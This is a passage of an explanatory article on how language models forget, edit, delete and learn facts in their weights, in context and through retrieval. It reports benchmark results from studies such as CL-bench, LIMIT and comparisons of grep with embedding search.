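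Some apparent forgetting may be reversible. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model that initially recalled 87% of a set of old facts, then removing a single direction from the change that training had made. The table compares models that had learned the same share of new facts.

| New facts learned | Old facts recalled, ordinary fine-tuning | Old facts recalled, one direction removed |
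|---|---|---|
| 21% | 81% | 88% |
| 34% | 73% | 88% |
| 66% | 72% | 79% |

Removing a random direction didn't help. The edit added no information about the old facts, so the ones that came back must still have been in the weights.

### Rewordings and sparse updates

Kaplan's model was trained on its new facts in one large shuffled set. An assistant that learned on the job would be trained on them one at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found that this does far more damage to what a model already knows. They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them in sequence, updating the weights on a batch of 64 rewordings of each statement before moving to the next. Afterwards, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, had dropped by 89%. With LoRA,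 which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, the drop was 71%.

More varied text helped the model learn. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into 1,824 passages, used a model to generate many study versions of each, and tested the trained models on 100 questions. Models trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA did much better on the new material than they had with single sentences, but they still forgot a good deal. The text also has to vary in word order. Berglund's 30 rewordings per fact did not help with reverse questions, because they all kept the original order.

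The group's own method changes very few weights. It needs a special memory layer, which in their model replaced one feed-forward layer with a million slots, each holding a key and a value. A token reads only 128 of the slots. Many of these serve general purposes such as grammar, so the method looks for slots that the new fact uses and other text mostly doesn't. It gives each slot i the score

(share of this batch's reads that go to slot i) × log(1,001 / (1 + n))

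where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text also read slot i. A slot that all 1,000 use scores zero. The method then updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. The model learned at least as much about the 1,000 facts as with the other methods, while its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%. Part of that advantage came from a different optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each update, but sparse updating still forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

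*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result from adding memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. Sparse updates raised the model's score on a medical exam by 2.5 points and kept two measures of existing ability within about a point of their starting values. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more on the exam but lost more elsewhere. So sparse updating reduces forgetting, but how much it limits learning seems to depend on the model and the task. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

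### Editing one fact: the moved launch

The imagined office has moved its launch from 3 May to 17 May, but the model's weights still contain the old date. The natural remedy seems to be fact editing, which aims to find the weights responsible for a single association and overwrite them without lengthy training.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) tested how deeply such changes go by checking whether an implanted fact carries over to related questions several logical steps away, survives direct challenge, and looks like genuine knowledge inside the network. Direct editing failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many generated documents that all assume the new fact often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

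A launch on 17 May doesn't contradict anything basic, so training on generated documents would have a fair chance of teaching the new date. But besides reciting the date, the assistant must infer that a trade fair on 10 May now comes before the launch and that posters with the old date are wrong. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models taught twenty facts one after another could easily recite a fresh fact but had more trouble using it. How long the fact lasts depends on how the developer trains the model on later ones, so next month's corrections could weaken this one.

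Editing one fact can also cause errors in the model's other answers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) replaces a true fact with a plausible alternative and checks which other answers change. It reports that errors spread more when the edited fact is better known. An edit about an obscure office launch would probably cause fewer errors than one about a change of prime minister.

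If the launch moves again, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure. *KARLA* (2026) compares continued fine-tuning on revised facts with a system that leaves the weights unchanged and looks the values up in an outside store. A developer can edit the store directly, whereas changing the weights takes many more training steps. The old fact does not vanish in either case, and the KARLA model sometimes gave the value it had memorised instead of the one it had looked up.

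### Deleting a fact

Suppose a developer trained an assistant on the office's files, including the supplier's contract number, and the supplier wants the number removed. The developer can fine-tune the model until it no longer gives the number, but it is much harder to show that the number is no longer in the weights.

A model that fails to give a number from a supplier's contract when asked may still have it in its weights. GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 12% of the WikiProfile facts, even with thinking. The model might produce the number if the prompt contained the page of the contract that leads up to it. It might also name the supplier when shown the number, since it may store the link from number to supplier separately from the link from supplier to number. And if removing one direction from a weight change can restore old facts, someone with access to the weights might undo the deletion.

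By definition, a fact is encoded if even one prompt retrieves it, so proving it absent would require showing that every possible prompt fails. A tester can do more than ask outright, for example by checking whether the model gives the true number a higher probability than random ones, as Berglund and colleagues did with names. But this still covers only the prompts the tester tried. The dependable alternative is for the developer to remove every copy of the contract from the training text and train a new model from scratch.

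## In-context learning: what a model can do with text it has just read

A ten-digit contract number that appears once in the training text will probably leave no usable trace in the weights. But if a user pastes the contract page into the context, the model can usually copy all ten digits. It can do this because of attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it.

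### How attention works

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far. It turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, then adds up the values in those proportions:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

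Here q is the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0 after this division, their shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the output is almost entirely the first token's value. The layer adds a transformed version of this output to the current token's vector, which then carries information from elsewhere in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices.

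Attention computes its keys and values from the text the model has just read, whereas the keys and values in the feed-forward layers are fixed weights. The model can therefore use a sentence as soon as it has processed it, even if nothing similar appeared in training.

### The key-value cache and its cost

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the key-value cache can store them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of the 405-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. Every token needs both a key and a value, so each one takes up

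32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

At 100,000 tokens the cache reaches about 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. Computing time also grows, because the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Reading 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons per attention head in each layer, and doubling the text quadruples that.

The cache holds far more detail per token than the weights can. Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its weights amount to about a thousandth of a byte for each. The cache uses 131,072 bytes for a token that takes up about four bytes as plain text. Much of that is surely redundant, but the difference helps explain why a model can copy a number after reading it once, when learning it in training might take hundreds of exposures.

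### Induction heads

Copying is the best understood thing that attention does with new text. Suppose the context contains "contract QX 4471" and the model has just written "QX" in its answer. In an early layer, one head attends from each token to the token directly before it, so the vector for "4471" records that "QX" came before it. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, forms a query from the new "QX" that matches keys carrying this record. It attends to "4471" and makes that token more probable. Together, the two heads continue any pattern of the form A B … A with B. The match depends on the tokens' position and identity rather than their meaning, so it works for strings the model has never seen. If two contracts begin with "QX", the head has two matches, and the model needs other information to select one.

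*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this improvement appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models can't form these heads and showed no such jump, unless the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

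Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off different kinds of heads in 12 models. Performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads, which copy earlier text. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards a more general mechanism.

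### A temporary weight update, or a guess about the task?

One theory holds that reading examples has the same effect as a small amount of training. Take a linear model y = Wx that starts with W = 0, and train it for one step on example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, using squared error and a step size η. The step gives

W = η(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + …)

so the prediction for a new input x is η(y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …). A simplified attention layer, without the exponential and the division, computes v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …. If each key is an example's input, each value is its output times η, and the query is the new input, the two results are identical. The layer behaves as though it had trained a small matrix memory on the examples, although no weight has changed.

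*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that small transformers trained on linear problems learn to do nearly the same computation as gradient descent, with further layers acting like further training steps. This is good evidence for simplified attention on linear problems, but the evidence is much weaker for language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared prompting LLaMA-7B with training it on the same examples, and found that the order of the examples affected the two differently. A training step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers.

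The rival theory is that the model already knows many tasks and uses the examples to infer which one the prompt calls for. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

with the sum running over all the tasks the model might be facing. Three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" make sentiment labelling far more probable than anything else. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed that this behaviour can arise from ordinary next-token training on text in which each document has a hidden theme. Its best-known support comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples must have been showing the models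 what kind of task it was, since they taught nothing true about the answers.

But models can also learn new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on varying numbers of regression problems. With few training problems, the models treated every new problem as one they had seen in training and did badly. Past a threshold, they solved new problems nearly as well as a standard statistical method. One could still call this inference, with "fit a line to these points" as the familiar task, but a theory that flexible rules out very little. The two accounts can also both be true, because one describes a computation and the other describes what it achieves. In a prompt, a few examples can pick out a familiar task, but an unfamiliar one needs examples that contain real information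 about it, and probably more of them.

### Learning a notation from examples

The imagined office's shipping notation is an unfamiliar task of this kind. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples at once. The model improved on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little written text. When the researchers swapped the labels in a sentiment task, the model could override their usual meanings after seeing a large number of examples, but not after a handful. On some tasks it did about as well as a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

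Explanations may help less than examples. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers, became a popular test because a model could be expected to know it only from a grammar book in its context. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's example sentences from its grammatical explanations and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Later models may make better use of explanations than these 2024 ones, but an office that wants its notation reproduced would do well to save worked examples along with any description of the rules.

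### Learning unfamiliar rules

CL-bench, a test that Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Tencent and Fudan University, requires more than copying or imitation. Its 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens with the prompt, contain material that models are unlikely to know, such as the law of an invented country or the manual of an invented product. In one task, the context is the documentation for a drone system, and a user who wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods demands a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, which does not exist, but its alternative plan left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone was to fly where.

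Experts wrote 1,899 tasks, each with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements. A model solves a task only if it meets all of them. The best of the ten original models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the context, a model solved less than 1%, so the test measures learning from the text. Models did worst on tasks where they had to find a law in data rather than apply one stated in the text. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average.

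The all-or-nothing scoring makes models look worse than they would on most tests. A model that met 95% of requirements, with its misses spread at random, would solve only about 43% of the tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of individual requirements but solved 22.6% of tasks. On 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and three-quarters of these misses concerned local rules about the form or procedure of an answer. In an example from the paper, a manual requires a log to carry the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing, so a model that reports the missing number but leaves out the flag fails the task.

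GPT-5.1 usually failed for reasons other than being unable to find such rules. When asked to list the requirements before answering, it recovered 94.4% of those that concerned local rules. Zhong and colleagues then had the model write its answer from its own list, check the draft against the list and repair any violations, which raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. None of the twelve other methods they tried, several of which search or reorganise the context, raised the share by more than one percentage point. Searching with the user's question tends to find passages about missing event numbers, but the rule about the flag may be elsewhere.

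Scores from September 2026 are only a little higher. The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports the results below. CL-bench Life is a companion test made of chats, activity logs and other personal records.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.3% |
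| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| The same Qwen3.6 model after training on context use | 24.6% | 13.8% |

The comparison leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems now do. It does show that training can improve a model's ability to use a context. The team took 3,515 public documents and changed their names, numbers and order, so that a model could not rely on having read the originals. It generated questions about them and kept only those that a stronger model answered much better with the document than without it. Training on about 10,000 of these questions brought a 35-billion-parameter model level with Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The trained model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, slipped from 20.9% to 20.4%, so it had become better at using documents without knowing more facts.

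### The same material, trained and read

A language model can gain different abilities from the same text depending on whether it reads the text in context or is trained on it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) named their paper *Latent learning* after experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty and later, when hungry, went straight to the food they had passed. The researchers argue that training gives language models little of this ability to learn things that are not yet useful.

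One of their tests closely resembles the office's notation. They invented 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols, and trained small transformers on the codebooks' definitions and on examples of encoded text. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoding example. The trained models could recite those definitions, and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in context, but they scored close to zero when they had to encode those symbols from memory.

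The reversal curse followed the same pattern. Models failed held-out reversals from memory but answered them when the original statement was in the context, where an attention head can start from either name and find the other. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether stored text could make up for this weakness by giving models the relevant training document again at test time, along with several irrelevant ones. With these documents in the context, the models largely solved both tests.

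Two conditions made the result better than a working product would probably achieve. The researchers supplied the right document, so the result didn't depend on a search finding it. The training data also included documents that stated a fact along with its reversal, or defined a codebook and then used it. When the researchers removed such documents, accuracy fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right text in the context. Models apparently need training in using one part of a document to work on another. Supplying earlier experience also helped agents find new goals in a maze, but their performance was still far from perfect.

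In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) later tested whether thinking could close the gap. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, on invented facts, then rewarded it for reaching correct answers after a long stretch of thinking. They compared this version with the original model given all the invented documents in its context.

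On syllogisms, where a model must combine two facts it has learned, a model trained to think did about as well as one reading the facts in context. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that the model had never practised thinking about. Adding rewritten versions of the facts to the training data, a common remedy, did not help with facts that had not been rewritten.

On strict reversals, reasoning before answering helped, but the model still did much worse than one that had the documents in its context and so didn't need to guess. In one successful attempt, the model was asked who was the free-diver that swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through the people it had learned about one by one and recalled what each was known for, rejecting Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer from the original reversal experiments. The model had learned to recall descriptions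 from names, so it could check each candidate without reversing a fact. This method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers the description, and on a single attempt the model was still wrong most of the time.

### Neglect, distraction and dilution

A model may fail to use relevant text in its context. Context degradation, or context rot, is the fall in accuracy as the context grows, even when the needed text is present.

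The classic example of models missing information in the middle of their context is now mostly out of date. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 54% when it was in the middle and 63% when it came last. With no documents at all, it scored 56%, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle. Within a year, Google reported near-perfect recall of a single odd sentence hidden in a million tokens.

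Similar text is a harder problem, and the attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose one token in the context scores 10 points higher than each of the others. In a context of n tokens its share of the attention is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

which comes to 96% for 1,000 tokens, 18% for 100,000 and 2% for a million. Training can widen the gap in scores, and a model has many heads, so real models do better than this suggests. But irrelevant text that resembles the target scores nearly as high as the target does, and then the gap itself is small. The moved launch is a case in point. A context with one note about 17 May and nine older documents about 3 May offers ten good matches for "launch date", nine of them out of date.

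Dilution can't be the whole explanation. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell when they padded problems with blank space, even when they blocked attention to the padding. Perhaps models are less practised at working across long distances.

Million-token models have improved quickly at telling similar passages apart. In one test, MRCR, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 18.5% on the eight-request version at a million tokens, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% but still lost track fairly often.

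*LongSocialBench* (2026) tests models on messier, real conversations, with questions about whole online discussion threads placed in the context. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0%, or 66.7% when prompted to reason step by step. The same prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 45.7% to 54.0% but slightly lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. These questions test comprehension as well as memory, so the errors are not all due to length. On CL-bench, all the models that Dou and colleagues examined by length did worse on longer inputs, but longer documents may also come with harder tasks.

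### Tasks that need nearly every line

A model can find one passage in a long text with a few attention heads that attend strongly to that passage. To count every complaint in a year of emails, it must judge hundreds of lines and keep a running total, and missing one complaint makes the answer wrong. On *Oolong* (2025), a test of this kind of aggregation by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on contexts of 128,000 tokens.

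Everyday requests often need this sort of completeness. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, had models list what they would need to find in the context for each task in CL-bench Life. Nearly half of the listed items called for finding everything that met some condition, such as every game in which the user lost a piece. In the original CL-bench, GPT-5.1 met 66% of completeness requirements, ten points below its average. A model can avoid part of the problem by writing a short program to do the counting, if the lines are regular enough for a program to classify.

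### Instructions that lose their hold

A model has to apply a standing instruction, such as "Delete nothing until I confirm", without being reminded. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), an early study by Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model drifted noticeably from their initial instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers attributed this partly to the opening instruction receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation gets longer.

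Models from late 2026 still make this mistake. In one CL-bench Life task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and says they aren't comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better. Qi and colleagues tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna, and all four answered in chess notation.

The group sorted the benchmark's requirements by how much of their wording appeared in the user's final request. The models met 81% of requirements whose wording mostly appeared there and 67% of the rest. This gap suggests that the wording of the latest request strongly influences what a model attends to. It doesn't cleanly measure the effect of distance, because a requirement missing from the request may be in the adjacent paragraph or 100,000 tokens back, and some requirements are harder for other reasons. When the models first wrote out a checklist that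 included rules from earlier turns, the average share of tasks they solved rose from 14.6% to 21.0%.

Models follow prohibitions a little more reliably than most rules, but not reliably enough for an agent that can delete files. GPT-5.1 met 80% of CL-bench requirements about what an answer must exclude, and 85% with the checklist of Zhong and colleagues. A harness can repeat the rule just before each risky action, so that it is close to the request again. It is safer for the harness to block deletions until the user confirms, because that doesn't depend on the model's attention.

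### When the session closes

Keeping earlier work in the context holds up well against more elaborate designs within a single run of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* scores 12 systems on sequences of related tasks, where experience from one task should help with the next. A system listed only as in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first, with an average reward of 0.196. Claude Code with the same model scores slightly lower, at 0.185, and costs more to run.

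The model loses everything it worked out from the text when the session ends and the server discards the key-value cache. A model that wrote the office's notation fluently on Monday can't read it in a new session on Tuesday. If attention does amount to a temporary weight update, that update lasts no longer than the cache.

The loss is permanent only if nobody kept the text. The same model can rebuild essentially the same keys and values by reading the same documents again. It can therefore recover the skill it learned from the dozen worked examples, or the number from the contract page, by rereading a saved transcript that contains them.

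## Retrieval-augmented generation: finding text in an outside store

A saved transcript helps a model only if the system can find the relevant part. Ten years of office files won't fit in a context window, so a search has to pick out a few pages for each question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, when they paired a language model with a search over Wikipedia passages.

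### The pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, which here represents a whole passage rather than a single token. Developers train the model on questions, each paired with one passage that answers it and several that don't, and adjust the weights so that the right passage scores highest. An index typically stores the embeddings in groups, so that a search can check the most promising groups instead of every chunk.

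When a question arrives, the same model embeds it. The system then measures how closely the question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding d point in the same direction:

similarity = q·d / (|q| |d|)

where |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. With only two numbers per embedding, a question at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and of 0 to a chunk at (−0.8, 0.6). The system keeps the chunks with the highest similarity, typically between 5 and 50 of them.

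Many systems then re-rank these candidates with a second model, called a re-ranker, which reads the question and each chunk together and scores how well they match. This helps because the embedding model reduced each chunk to a list of numbers before the user asked the question, and may have lost a detail that matters for the answer. A re-ranker is too slow to run on millions of chunks but quick enough for fifty. Finally, the software places the best chunks in the context along with the question, and the language model answers.

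When a document changes, the software embeds only the affected chunks again. To delete a document, an administrator removes its chunks and their embeddings.

### What splitting can destroy

Splitting a document carelessly into chunks for search can separate a figure from the information needed to interpret it. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) measured this problem in the 780-page annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000) and others in crore (10 million), and state the unit in a header that is typically 13 lines above the figure. With chunks of 800 characters, 67% of the chunks that contained table figures did not include the unit. A model that reads such a chunk can misstate an amount by a factor of 100 and has no way to detect the error.

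Larger chunks helped, and so did a splitter that copies the nearest headers into each chunk. At 2,000 characters, the improved splitter cut the share of chunks without a unit from 18% to 0.3%. But about 28% of chunks still lacked the financial year. Changing the chunk size hardly affected this, because in some tables the year appears only once and the table continues for many pages.

A similar problem could affect the imagined office's shipping notation. If each of its dozen worked examples ends up in a separate chunk and the search returns five chunks, the model has fewer than half of the examples to learn from.

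### Searching for exact words

An older kind of search matches words directly instead of using embeddings. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, adds up a score for each word that the question and a passage share. Rare words count for more, with a weight of roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is how many contain the word. In a store of a million passages, the weight is about 11.5 for a word that appears in ten of them and 0.7 for a word that appears in half. A simpler tool, grep, prints every line that contains a given string or pattern.

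Word search and embedding search fail in opposite ways. A word search for "QX 4471" finds the contract with that number, but an embedding may capture little more than that the page is a supplier's contract, which is also true of fifty other pages. A word search for "vendor agreement" misses a page that only says "supplier contract", which an embedding search would probably find.

Systems can run both and merge the two lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and ignores the search scores. A passage that comes third in both lists earns 0.0317 points, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307).

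### A limit on what embeddings can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that for any fixed embedding size, a large enough collection contains sets of documents that can never be the top results together, whatever the question.

The smallest case is an embedding that consists of one number. Suppose four documents have the embeddings 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the system scores each by multiplying it by the question's number. If the question's number is positive, documents 3 and 4 come out on top. If it is negative, documents 1 and 2 do. Four documents form six pairs, and these are the only two that the search can ever return. No wording of the question will produce documents 1 and 4. (Ranking by distance instead of by multiplication would add one more pair, documents 2 and 3.)

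A second number per embedding is enough to make all six pairs possible, for instance with three documents at the corners of a triangle and the fourth in the middle. But the number of possible sets grows very quickly as documents are added, and each embedding needs more numbers too.

The general proof counts how many questions fit into the space. Take two different sets of documents, each with a question that should return it. Some document i is only in the first set, and some document j is only in the second. The first question must score i above j by a clear gap, and the second must score j above i by the same gap, so the two questions can't have nearly the same embedding. Every set therefore needs a question that keeps a minimum distance from all the others, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many. For embeddings of length one, this gives

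d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, and 2γ is the required gap in score between the documents in a set and those outside it. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, returning every possible set of 10 takes at least 52 dimensions. Every set of 100 takes 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. Web-scale search engines mostly use embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,000.

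Nobody needs a search engine to return every possible set of documents, such as a tax form together with a cricket report. But people do ask for odd combinations, like novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand, and agents write searches with five or more conditions. The theorem doesn't show which useful combinations will fail.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether the problem arises with ordinary language. Its 50,000 documents describe invented people and what they like, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents answer it. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them.

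Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100, while BM25 scored close to perfect. The questions suit word search because a document about someone who likes sports cars contains the words "sports cars". In a version with only the 46 documents, the researchers replaced the words for what people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below most embedding models' scores, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39%.

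The theorem explains only part of the embedding models' failure. When the researchers set the numbers directly instead of having a model compute them from text, 12 dimensions were enough to return every pair from the 46 documents. Real models with up to 4,096 dimensions still found fewer than 60% of the right documents in their top two results. Part of the failure must therefore come from how these models learn from text, and training on similar examples hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it read the 46 documents in its context. This is a good argument for re-ranking, although a re-ranker can only promote documents that the first search found.

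Making embeddings longer does not reliably solve the problem either. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* that adding dimensions kept improving results on tasks similar to the training data, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On unfamiliar tasks the effect was harder to predict, and longer embeddings sometimes did worse.

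Some subjects are also harder to find than others. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for Wikipedia subjects using related ones. For example, they used Romanesque architecture to search for a church called St Martin's. Contriever, a standard embedding model, placed the target in the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Stronger models did much better, but all had blind spots. The researchers could partly predict from a subject's embedding whether a search would miss it, and adding background text about such subjects to the index improved the results.

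Both kinds of search rely on the question resembling the text it needs. If a user asks an agent to tidy up last year's invoices, neither is likely to return the office's standing instruction, "Delete nothing until I confirm".

### Letting the agent search

In the basic pipeline, the software searches once and the model gets only that result. This can be worse than no search at all. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, gave models the five best-matching abstracts for each question. When the right abstract was missing, the models tended to treat the answer as unavailable, even when they could have answered from memory. In one test, a model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. *MuninAI* replaced the single search with a loop of searching and checking.

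An agent can search in a loop, writing its own query, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. It can find a supplier's name in one document and use it to look up the contract in another. It can also correct a bad query, so a crude search tool may be good enough. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex explore folders of code mainly with tools such as grep, and need no index.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared word search with embedding search inside such agents in *Is Grep All You Need?*. They tested five models in four harnesses, using 116 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the group's own, Chronos. The search results went either directly into the context (inline) or into a file that the agent had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three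 of the models.

| Model and harness | Embeddings, inline | Words, inline | Embeddings, file | Words, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
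| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

With inline results, word search scored higher than embedding search in all ten pairings of model and harness. The narrowest margin was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions, and the widest was 86.2% to 62.9%. The harness mattered about as much as the kind of search. Claude Opus 4.6 with word search answered 93.1% of the questions correctly in Chronos but 76.7% in Claude Code. When results are in files, the agent has to open a file to see them, which adds a step it can get wrong. In that setup, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten pairings, and GPT-5.4 in Codex with word search fell to 55.2%, from 93.1% with inline results.

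Sen and colleagues don't claim that word search is better in general. Their questions are about exact dates, counts and preferences, which usually appear explicitly in the chat history. They think embeddings might do better on tasks where the evidence is rarely literal, such as synthesizing scientific abstracts.

There are other reasons for caution. Chronos gives the model 15 passages from an embedding search before it starts, even in the word-search condition. In the study's second experiment, which varied how much irrelevant chat surrounded the evidence, embeddings scored higher in five of nine pairings when the agents searched the full histories. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% there with word search, against 76.7% in the first experiment. If nominally similar runs can differ by 17 points, the individual margins in the table don't mean much. The study does establish that grep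 can compete with embeddings when an agent uses it.

Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, asked agents 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Agents with an embedding index answered 65.2% correctly, while agents that explored with tools like grep answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. The gap comes largely from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.3% with the index and 39.7% without. For the other three models, the gap was between 6 and 11 points. The exploring agents also handed their searches to a sub-agent that returned a condensed result, and 41.8% of their failures occurred at that hand-off. The test therefore compares two whole designs, and part of the exploring agents' lower score comes from the hand-off rather than from grep.

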